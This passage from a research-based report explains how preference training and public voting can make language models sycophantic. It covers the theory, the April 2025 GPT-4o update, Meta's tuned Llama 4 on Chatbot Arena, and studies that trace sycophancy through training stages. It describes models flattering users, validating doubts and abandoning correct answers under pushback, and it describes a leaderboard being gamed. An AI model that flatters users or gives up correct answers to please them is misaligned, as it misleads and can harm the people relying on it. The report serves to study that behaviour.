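The table assumes that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another. In practice, rewards vary within each group, and exponential weights favour the highest-reward answers in each, so the direction of the change can depend on β.

Shapira and colleagues give a general example, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while 19 in 20 corrections earn nothing and one in 20 is excellent and earns 3 points. Agreement earns more on average, 1 point against 0.15. At β = 1, a model that began by agreeing 30 per cent of the time agrees 37 per cent of the time. But at β = 2 it agrees only 13 per cent of the time, because the few excellent corrections now carry the most weight.

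This hopeful case may be realistic. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a correction with an explanation usually scored higher than a convincing confirmation of the misconception, while a bare "I don't think that's right" almost never did. If a model sometimes writes good explanations, hard training might make it write more of them. The same arithmetic favors agreement when a few agreeing answers are unusually appealing.

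### The pool's bias on one prompt

The reward gap has to come from somewhere. In the theory it comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, since no other comparison bears directly on which group deserves more. They measure the raters' bias on a prompt as

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that a rater from the pool prefers the agreeing answer. If P is 55 per cent for every pair, B is about 0.20. With unlimited data, and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the reward tilt, meaning the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections.

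B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the rest are grovelling and win 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09 because the grovelling answers lose so heavily.

A negative B means that very light training reduces agreement, but stronger training can increase it. At β = 1, agreement in this example rises from 30 to 37 per cent because the model has almost stopped grovelling and agrees more tactfully. B reliably indicates whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is weak or the answers within each group earn similar rewards.

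### Where the individual rater drops out

P describes the whole pool of raters, and no individual rater appears in B, the reward or the formula for the trained model. A pool in which every rater chooses agreement 55 per cent of the time has the same P as one in which 55 raters in 100 always choose it and the other 45 never do. Both pools therefore produce the same trained model, which at β = 10 agrees with mistaken users 76 per cent of the time.

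Information about raters can enter only through the prompt, x. If a developer put a profile of the rater next to the user's message, x would include that profile, and P would describe raters who fit it. The model could then treat the two factions in the second pool differently. Hiding the rater replaces each faction's P with the average and leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects ratings but isn't given to the reward model, and a rater's identity is one of their main examples. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average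 chance of beating the other answers across everyone in the pool.

They illustrate the consequences with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

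The averaging even covers differences within one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the pool's preference as an average over raters' states while they work, so random effects of tiredness or stress cancel out but shared effects remain.

When biases are as small as those in the datasets, the link from B to the reward is less secure than the formulas suggest, because real choices may not fit any single scale of reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still guarantees a positive reward tilt if B is large compared with the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs. A B of 0.20, which corresponds to a 55 per cent preference, is near the limit of this guarantee. When win probabilities range from 10 to 90 per cent, an average error of 2 percentage points is enough to remove it. That is a worst case, and the tilt may well be there anyway.

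### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement, using the two usual kinds of test prompt. In some, the user added a mistaken guess to a factual question, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 answers, 64 when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

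The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The rate was about the same for each reward model, so the larger ones were no better.

Most prompts, then, tilted towards correction, but the model can still end up agreeing more often overall. Suppose that 35 per cent of prompts have a tilt of +0.20, the other 65 per cent have a tilt of −0.20, and the model initially agrees 10 per cent of the time on both groups. At β = 10 it agrees 45 per cent of the time on the first group and about 1.5 per cent on the second, or 17 per cent overall.

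The overall rate rises because agreement on the second group cannot fall below zero, while agreement on the first group can rise a long way. Under unlimited pressure the model would always agree on the first group and never on the second, so its overall rate would be 35 per cent. This would improve a model that began by agreeing half of the time, but make one that was already fairly honest much worse.

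### Choosing the best of several answers

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test whether the tilt predicts behaviour. A model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Increasing N raises the optimisation pressure without further training.

Only the ranking of the answers matters here. Suppose every agreeing answer ranks above every correction, even if only slightly. A model that agrees 30 per cent of the time would then return a correction only if all N of its answers were corrections, so it would agree at a rate of 1 − 0.7^N. With four answers that is 76 per cent, the same as at β = 10 in the table. In practice the rewards of the two groups overlap, so agreement rises more slowly.

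The researchers sorted the prompts by their measured tilt and ran best-of-N selection with a different model. As N grew, that model agreed with mistaken users more often on the prompts that tilted towards agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

The test is not very demanding, since the reward model that measured the tilt also picked the winning answers. But it does provide evidence that the tilt carries over from one model's answers to another's. Across the full set of prompts, the second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. Reinforcement learning is closer to how developers train assistants, but this is a single comparison, and Shapira and colleagues do not report the tilt of the reward used in that training.

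The 30 to 40 per cent figure is also rough. For the agreeing answers, the model was instructed not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so those answers probably sounded more confident. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, even when the answers are correct. Shapira and colleagues accept that some of the tilt toward agreement may reflect style, and they did not control for length.

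Some of the prompts are also odd. In one published example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so a reward model ought to favour agreement. If the count included such prompts, part of the measured preference for agreement was justified.

The reward models were small by commercial standards, and two of them date from 2023 or earlier, but tests by Fein and colleagues found the problem in newer ones too. Their method didn't need answers written under special instructions, though it covered only questions with a fixed set of options.

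A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody measured B for the people whose choices trained these reward models. A tilt could come from those raters, or it could be the reward model's own mistake, like the taste for jargon that people did not share. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters by assuming a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. The experiments support the step from reward to behaviour better than the step from raters to reward. (The same formulas yield a penalty on agreement that would cancel the drift, but the researchers did not train a model with it.)

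### When the person who asks also rates

B takes the raters' preference as given. That preference could come from a liking for supportive answers or from a misconception that the rater shares with the user. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating, in which people rate answers to their own prompts, produces more sycophantic models.

Suppose that people who hold a certain misconception choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40 per cent of the time. If the users who hold the misconception do the rating, P is 80 per cent and B is about 1.39. If independent raters do it instead, and one in ten of them holds the misconception, P falls to 44 per cent and B to about −0.24, so training would reduce agreement. But if more than a quarter of the independent raters held the misconception, they would favour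 agreement again, so independent raters are little help against very popular errors.

Using separate raters also does not remove the preference for supportive answers. If raters who knew better still chose agreement 52 per cent of the time, out of kindness to the user, the same independent pool would choose it about 55 per cent of the time. In the first example, that preference became 76 per cent agreement at β = 10.

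Author-coupled rating also prevents opposite beliefs from cancelling. Suppose the public is evenly split on a question, and people choose the answer that takes their own side 80 per cent of the time. Independent raters would split evenly on every prompt, and B would be zero. If users rate answers to their own prompts, each side rewards agreement with itself, and B is 1.39 for both. A reward model trained on these ratings can learn to favour whatever the user believes, even though the data favour neither side overall. This can happen even if the developer has removed every name and profile, because the prompt still reveals what the rater thinks.

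According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), large AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators to label preference data. The paper proposes collecting more comparisons from users, who are far more numerous and can give an opinion with little extra effort. It focuses mainly on careless ratings and offers a way to filter them out, but a filter for carelessness would not catch a user who sincerely prefers to hear that they are right.

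Existing studies only hint at whether the conjecture is true. In the live-chat experiment, people liked flattery aimed at themselves, while raters of the rewritten pairs were indifferent to flattery of strangers. This contrast fits the conjecture, but the two studies differ in much besides who was asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured margins in favour of agreeable answers in three datasets, but they did not separate the ratings by who wrote the prompt, so their results don't settle the question either.

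One of those datasets, Community Alignment, might allow a better test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that the 3,603 annotators judged answers both to ready-made prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could compare how often the same person chose the agreeable answer for the two kinds of prompt.

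The comparison would be imperfect. The ready-made prompts served to reveal differences in values, so few may contain a false claim, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first in a conversation. A cleaner experiment would have people write down something they believe, then rate answers to their own message and to a stranger's message containing a different mistake. If the conjecture is right, they should favour agreement more when rating answers to their own message, and the difference would show how much of B a developer could remove by using separate raters.

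## Votes from the public: the GPT-4o update and Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. The same month, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its new Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked far above the version that Meta released. Both companies relied on ratings from the public, and the people who rated the answers had generally written the prompts too, so these are cases of author-coupled rating on a very large scale.

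### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday they started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

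The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

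A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal has a reward tilt of −0.10, slightly against agreeing with mistaken users, and the thumbs have one of +0.20. The combined tilt is −0.04 if the thumbs make up a fifth of the total reward and +0.05 if they make up half. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, with β = 10, a model that began by agreeing 30 per cent of the time would end up agreeing 22 per cent of the time in the first case and 41 per cent in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has published neither its weights nor a breakdown of how much each change contributed.

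OpenAI's explanations suggest that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The company said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams had examined the update and blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users liked.

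But the new signal can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. That version dated from late March, before the signal was added, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have influenced that version too, since OpenAI says it regularly uses them to shape its models.

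Of the changes in the update, memory is the most relevant to hiding the rater, because it gives the model information about the user who may rate its answer. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. If tailoring answers to individual users had been the main cause, we would expect memory to have a broader effect. However, the model could also tailor its answers using only the user's message, and nobody has published a comparison of the update with and without memory.

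### Liked in testing

The public's preferences could also shape the update after training. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and a handful did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to small groups of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing a version this way is much like best-of-N selection, with users in place of the reward model, and it can favour flattery even if the training itself doesn't.

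Most of the other checks looked good. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that some of the people whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt found it slightly off, but that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees described a clearer warning to the newspaper, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

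Why did a model that did so well in A/B tests cause such an outcry? One possibility is that flattery is pleasant for a few days and tiresome later, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. But the complaints began almost at once. Another is that the people who complained online were unlike the average user. Some users certainly liked GPT-4o's manner. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among those who found its successor cold, although only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. (They were defending later versions, not the one withdrawn in April.)

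An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, but too small a share to noticeably affect an average rating, even if all of them were worse off. In the experiment with simulated thumbs, a model singled out such users when it could recognise them. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that GPT-4o did this.

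OpenAI gave more weight to what users liked, chose the version they liked best, and got a model that flattered people in general. That is what one would expect if users share a mild taste for flattery, but the incident is fairly limited evidence for this because several other things changed at the same time. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and compare the two.

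### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launching a model and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and to let volunteers try some models before launch. These measures add judgements that don't depend on what the average user enjoys.

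OpenAI's other plans still relied on users' reactions. It said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and that it would offer a choice of personalities because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. That choice lets people with different tastes get different answers, but it also lets someone who wants flattery ask for it.

Commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees this safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

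### How the blind vote works

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is closer to an experiment. The site hides the names of the two models until after the vote so that a famous brand gets no advantage. Its operators, who have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and, more recently, Arena, discard votes where an answer reveals which model wrote it.

Voters don't see which models they are comparing, and the models receive only the conversation, without the voter's name, profile or voting history. This is roughly equivalent to a developer hiding the rater from the model, except that the prompt may reveal the voter's opinion. A model that wins consistently across thousands of these contests must mostly be giving answers that many different voters like, whether because they are correct or because they are charming.

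Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into scores for AI models instead of single answers. It publishes the scores on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess.

### Second place and thirty-second place

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the new models. That score put the experimental version second, but the version Meta had released was a different one. Meta's fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

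*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the released version of Llama 4 ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena's operators tested it. The operators had already published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. They said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what they expected from developers.

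Meta denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This confirms that Meta chose the model to suit the test, but it does not show how Meta tuned the Arena version or whether it used votes to do so.

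The fall of 30 places could reflect a small difference in score, because scores on the leaderboard were often very close. The two versions may also have differed in more than style. Still, the gap suggests that a developer can gain a good deal by appealing to voters about whom the model knows almost nothing.

### Length, layout and good cheer

The Arena's operators had already tried to measure how much style affects the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called style control, which adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

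P(A beats B) = σ(strength_A − strength_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z's are differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, so a 520-word answer counts as barely longer than a 500-word one (20/1,020, or 0.02), while a 40-word answer counts as much longer than a 20-word one (20/60, or 0.33). The features are rescaled to make them comparable, and the regression then estimates the weights γ and the models' strengths together, so that a model gets less credit for votes that can be predicted from its style.

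Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. An answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal answer. That is about as large as the advantage of agreeable answers in the preference datasets. It was still enough to rearrange the ranking:

| Model (August 2024) | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
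|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control can't distinguish padding from substance. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and style control then takes away credit the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this. When Bharadwaj and colleagues artificially lengthened answers, people usually preferred the shorter version, so part of Arena voters' apparent preference for length is probably a preference for what long answers tend to contain.

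With style control on, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Length and formatting, as the Arena measures them, therefore explain only part of its success. Tone may explain some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 per cent of contests and negative ones in 78 per cent. LMArena's example of a very positive answer begins by calling a trivia question "very specific and delightful", so this category overlaps with flattery.

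Experimental Llama 4 fell in the rankings when the operators controlled for tone, emojis and formatting together. The weight for emojis was almost zero, so they probably won it few votes. Tone also had much smaller weights than length, and the win rates above are not adjusted for the quality of the answers. If the best new models are also the most cheerful, cheerfulness will look more popular than it is. Voters generally liked cheerful answers, but very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

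### Choosing among private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena contests and found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants there in the lead-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They argue that a company can test many variants and publish only the best score.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test several variants and that the advantage is small. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough on the Elo scale to win 51.6 per cent of contests against an otherwise equal model. New votes then shrink this gain towards zero.

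New votes correct for luck, but not for a bias that most voters share. If 27 variants are equally good, one will come first by chance, and new votes will soon correct the mistake. But if one variant is chattier than the rest and most voters like chattiness, new voters will like it too, and its lead will last however many votes the site collects. LMArena regards any sizeable lasting gain as a real improvement in the model. That is true only if voters reward quality alone, and LMArena's own work on style gives reasons to doubt that they do.

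Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix. As they raised it from zero to 70 per cent, their model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what human voters like.

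The rules are now stricter. Since September 2025, models tested anonymously have carried a "preliminary" label after release until they collect enough new votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. These rules would have kept the experimental Llama 4 off the leaderboard unless Meta had released it. However, developers may still test several variants and receive conversation data from those tests, so a company can tune a model to voters' tastes as long as it releases that model.

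Arena has kept finding biases that voters share. In May 2026 it reported two in votes from people who were in the middle of a chat when the site offered them a second answer. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression, as it had for length. In June it opened a leaderboard for AI agents that also counts what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

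## Where sycophancy appears during training

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-4o before and after its training on users' ratings, but a few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, along with most of the training data. If raters' biases cause most sycophancy, it should rise sharply at the stage that uses preference data. Four studies from 2026 tested this and got conflicting results.

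### The stages

Training usually has four stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. Some developers add a shorter round on selected text, called mid-training.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers.
3. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The usual method is DPO.
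4. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it earns a reward when its answer passes an automatic check, such as having the right result for a sum.

Preference data are used directly only in the third stage. They can also affect the second stage indirectly, because other models trained on preferences often write the example answers.

### High scores before any preference data

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests on small open models at every stage of training. The models were SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. In the pushback test, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a user then insists on a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented article. In half of the trials, the wrong answer comes before the question instead. The score is the share of trials in which a right answer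 turns into a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe their views and ask a question with two options, so a model that ignored those views would score about 50 per cent. The third test is ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
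| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. On the opinion test it added nothing for SmolLM3 and 7.2 points for Tülu 3, mainly on philosophy questions. Most of the rise on the social test had happened by the end of fine-tuning on examples.

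The table leaves out SmolLM3's mid-training, after which the model gave in to pushback in only 24.5 per cent of trials. Fine-tuning on examples then raised that rate to 53.4 per cent. So a model can become much more sycophantic without any preference data, although in this case the base model had given in more often.

Yang and colleagues point out that, before preference optimisation, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the scores they had after it. On the opinion test, this comparison overstates the importance of the earlier stages, because even a model with no lean scores 50. Measured from 50, Tülu 3's lean after fine-tuning on examples was 83 per cent of its lean after preference optimisation, and OLMo 3's was only 68 per cent of its final lean. But most of OLMo 3's later rise, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where raters' tastes are an unlikely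 cause.

The researchers also searched the training data for the source of sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Average activation was broadly similar for fine-tuning examples and preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

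That is fairly weak evidence. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of school mathematics problems about invented people, such as a farmer weighing his cows, which do not seem sycophantic. Counting examples is also a poor way to assess preference optimisation, which trains a model on the difference between two answers. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on this measure than the rejected ones.

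### What agreement means in a base model

A base model may agree with a user simply because it predicts text, and in ordinary writing, people who describe themselves as conservative usually go on to express conservative opinions. On the social test, only 15 to 48 per cent of the base models' replies were coherent and relevant, and the scores above count only those.

Researchers disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues later found the same tendency in Google's large base models, and found that it increased after instruction tuning. However, the blogger nostalgebraist found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

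Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount this dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and argue that the two sides were partly measuring different things. They tested 13 model versions from five families. In some tests, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question, and in others the user objected after the model answered.

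They also separated the influence of a claim from the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong answer, B, by 1 point of log-odds, so the model prefers it by 73 to 27. A claim that pushes the model 2 points towards B changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 5 points, the same push leaves the right answer 3 points ahead. The model then looks less sycophantic, although the claim has as much influence as before. In these models, training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20.

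Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to a notoriously unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly kept that ranking. Across ten such comparisons, base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. But part of the effect isn't deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved the models at least half as far as the professor's claim did.

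The tendency to give in when a user objects to an answer developed differently. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could do the test mostly kept their answers. Every version saved later in training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on examples, and preference optimisation reduced it. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute, it grew at every stage.

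Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that many models already gave way to users before fine-tuning. They tested 741 checkpoints, or saved copies, from 30 lines of models. They asked moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and the user then disagreed with it, questioned it or sent a neutral message.

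At the end of its main pretraining, OLMo 3 reversed the verdict 46 per cent of the time even when the user sent a neutral message that expressed no opinion. Yang and colleagues' pushback test has no neutral message as a control, so base models' high scores on it probably include many reversals that had little to do with pressure.

Huang and Cai subtracted these unprompted reversals and still found substantial sycophancy before fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion raised the reversal rate by 24 points at the end of main pretraining and by 59 points only 2,000 steps into mid-training, after the developers had introduced text containing instructions. In Apertus, a Swiss model, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning on examples, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lines of models, the median change between the base model and the released model was 11 points, with the effect rising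 in some lines and falling in others.

### Learning from the model that wrote the better answer

The strongest evidence that sycophancy jumps at preference optimisation comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on examples and 32 per cent of the time after preference optimisation.

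To find out why, they looked at how the developers had made the preference data. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote one answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the other, and the larger model's answer was automatically marked as preferred. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

Training OLMo 3 on these pairs alone raised the rate from 12 per cent to 35 per cent. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were marked as preferred, training lowered the rate to 0.6 per cent instead.

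The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain this. Call the writer of the preferred answers C and the writer of the rejected ones R. If one of them wrote answer y and the other wrote y′, predicting the winner means guessing which of the two came from C. The chance that it was y is

p_C(y) p_R(y′) / [p_C(y) p_R(y′) + p_C(y′) p_R(y)],

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each writer would produce a given answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

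r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

Putting that reward into the solution for the ideal trained model gives

P_trained(y) = P_start(y) × (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^β / Z,

where β is the optimisation pressure, as before. (Blank and colleagues follow the usual notation for DPO, in which β means the inverse of this, so the exponent there would be 1/β.)

The trained model moves towards whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted it to. If C writes better explanations but also gives in more easily, training can pass on both traits.

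Blank and colleagues approximated this reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates, which is about 3.1 for the Qwen pair. They then trained 15 more models, using different pairs of writers from three model families. The log ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became.

The preference data contained almost nothing that looked like the behaviour. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn. Just 11 examples included a factual correction by the user, and no answer in those examples gave in sycophantically. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer won only 10.6 per cent of the time. If every such pair had those odds, the reward tilt would be about −2.1, strongly against agreement. A developer who checked only for rewarded agreement, as the covariance result of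 Shapira and colleagues suggests, would have found no reason for concern.

Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce sycophancy either, and 75,000 pairs picked at random were enough to produce the full effect. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer had much the same result as DPO. Copying only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so the rejected answers also contributed.

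### Who labelled the preference data

None of this depends on a human rater who likes agreement. In fact, AI judges or fixed pairings decided the winners in the preference data of all three models that Yang and colleagues studied:

| Model | Source of the answers | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Half from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, most of the rest from 23 open models | The larger Qwen model won automatically; GPT-4.1 judged the answers from the 23 models |
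| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 itself and other models | A GPT judge |
| SmolLM3 | The Tülu 3 data, plus a set named after the same two Qwen models | A GPT judge, and apparently the same automatic rule |

OLMo 3's jump is therefore evidence that preference optimisation can make a model more sycophantic, but not that human raters do. The flat results for SmolLM3 do not rule out an effect from human raters either. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. Their results support the narrower claim that preference optimisation with labels from AI judges or fixed pairings was not the main source of sycophancy in three small models.

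No human rater had judged these models' answers before preference optimisation, so ratings of those answers can't explain the high scores at that stage. Human ratings could still have had an indirect influence. Yang and colleagues note that large commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training of their own. If human ratings trained one of them to flatter, its example answers could pass the habit on to a model that was never trained on ratings. The GPT judges might also have learned some of their preferences from people.

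Yang and colleagues examined one set of human preferences, 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies. On their measure of sycophancy, the reply users preferred scored higher in about 52 per cent of pairs. That is a very slight lean, and the measure also gives high scores to problems about cows. None of the three models was trained on those replies.

The other models in the tracing studies don't supply the missing evidence. Yao and colleagues compared only the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so their results can't separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of fine-tuning on examples. OLMo 2 became more sycophantic at the preference stage, but this would implicate human raters only if people had labelled its data.

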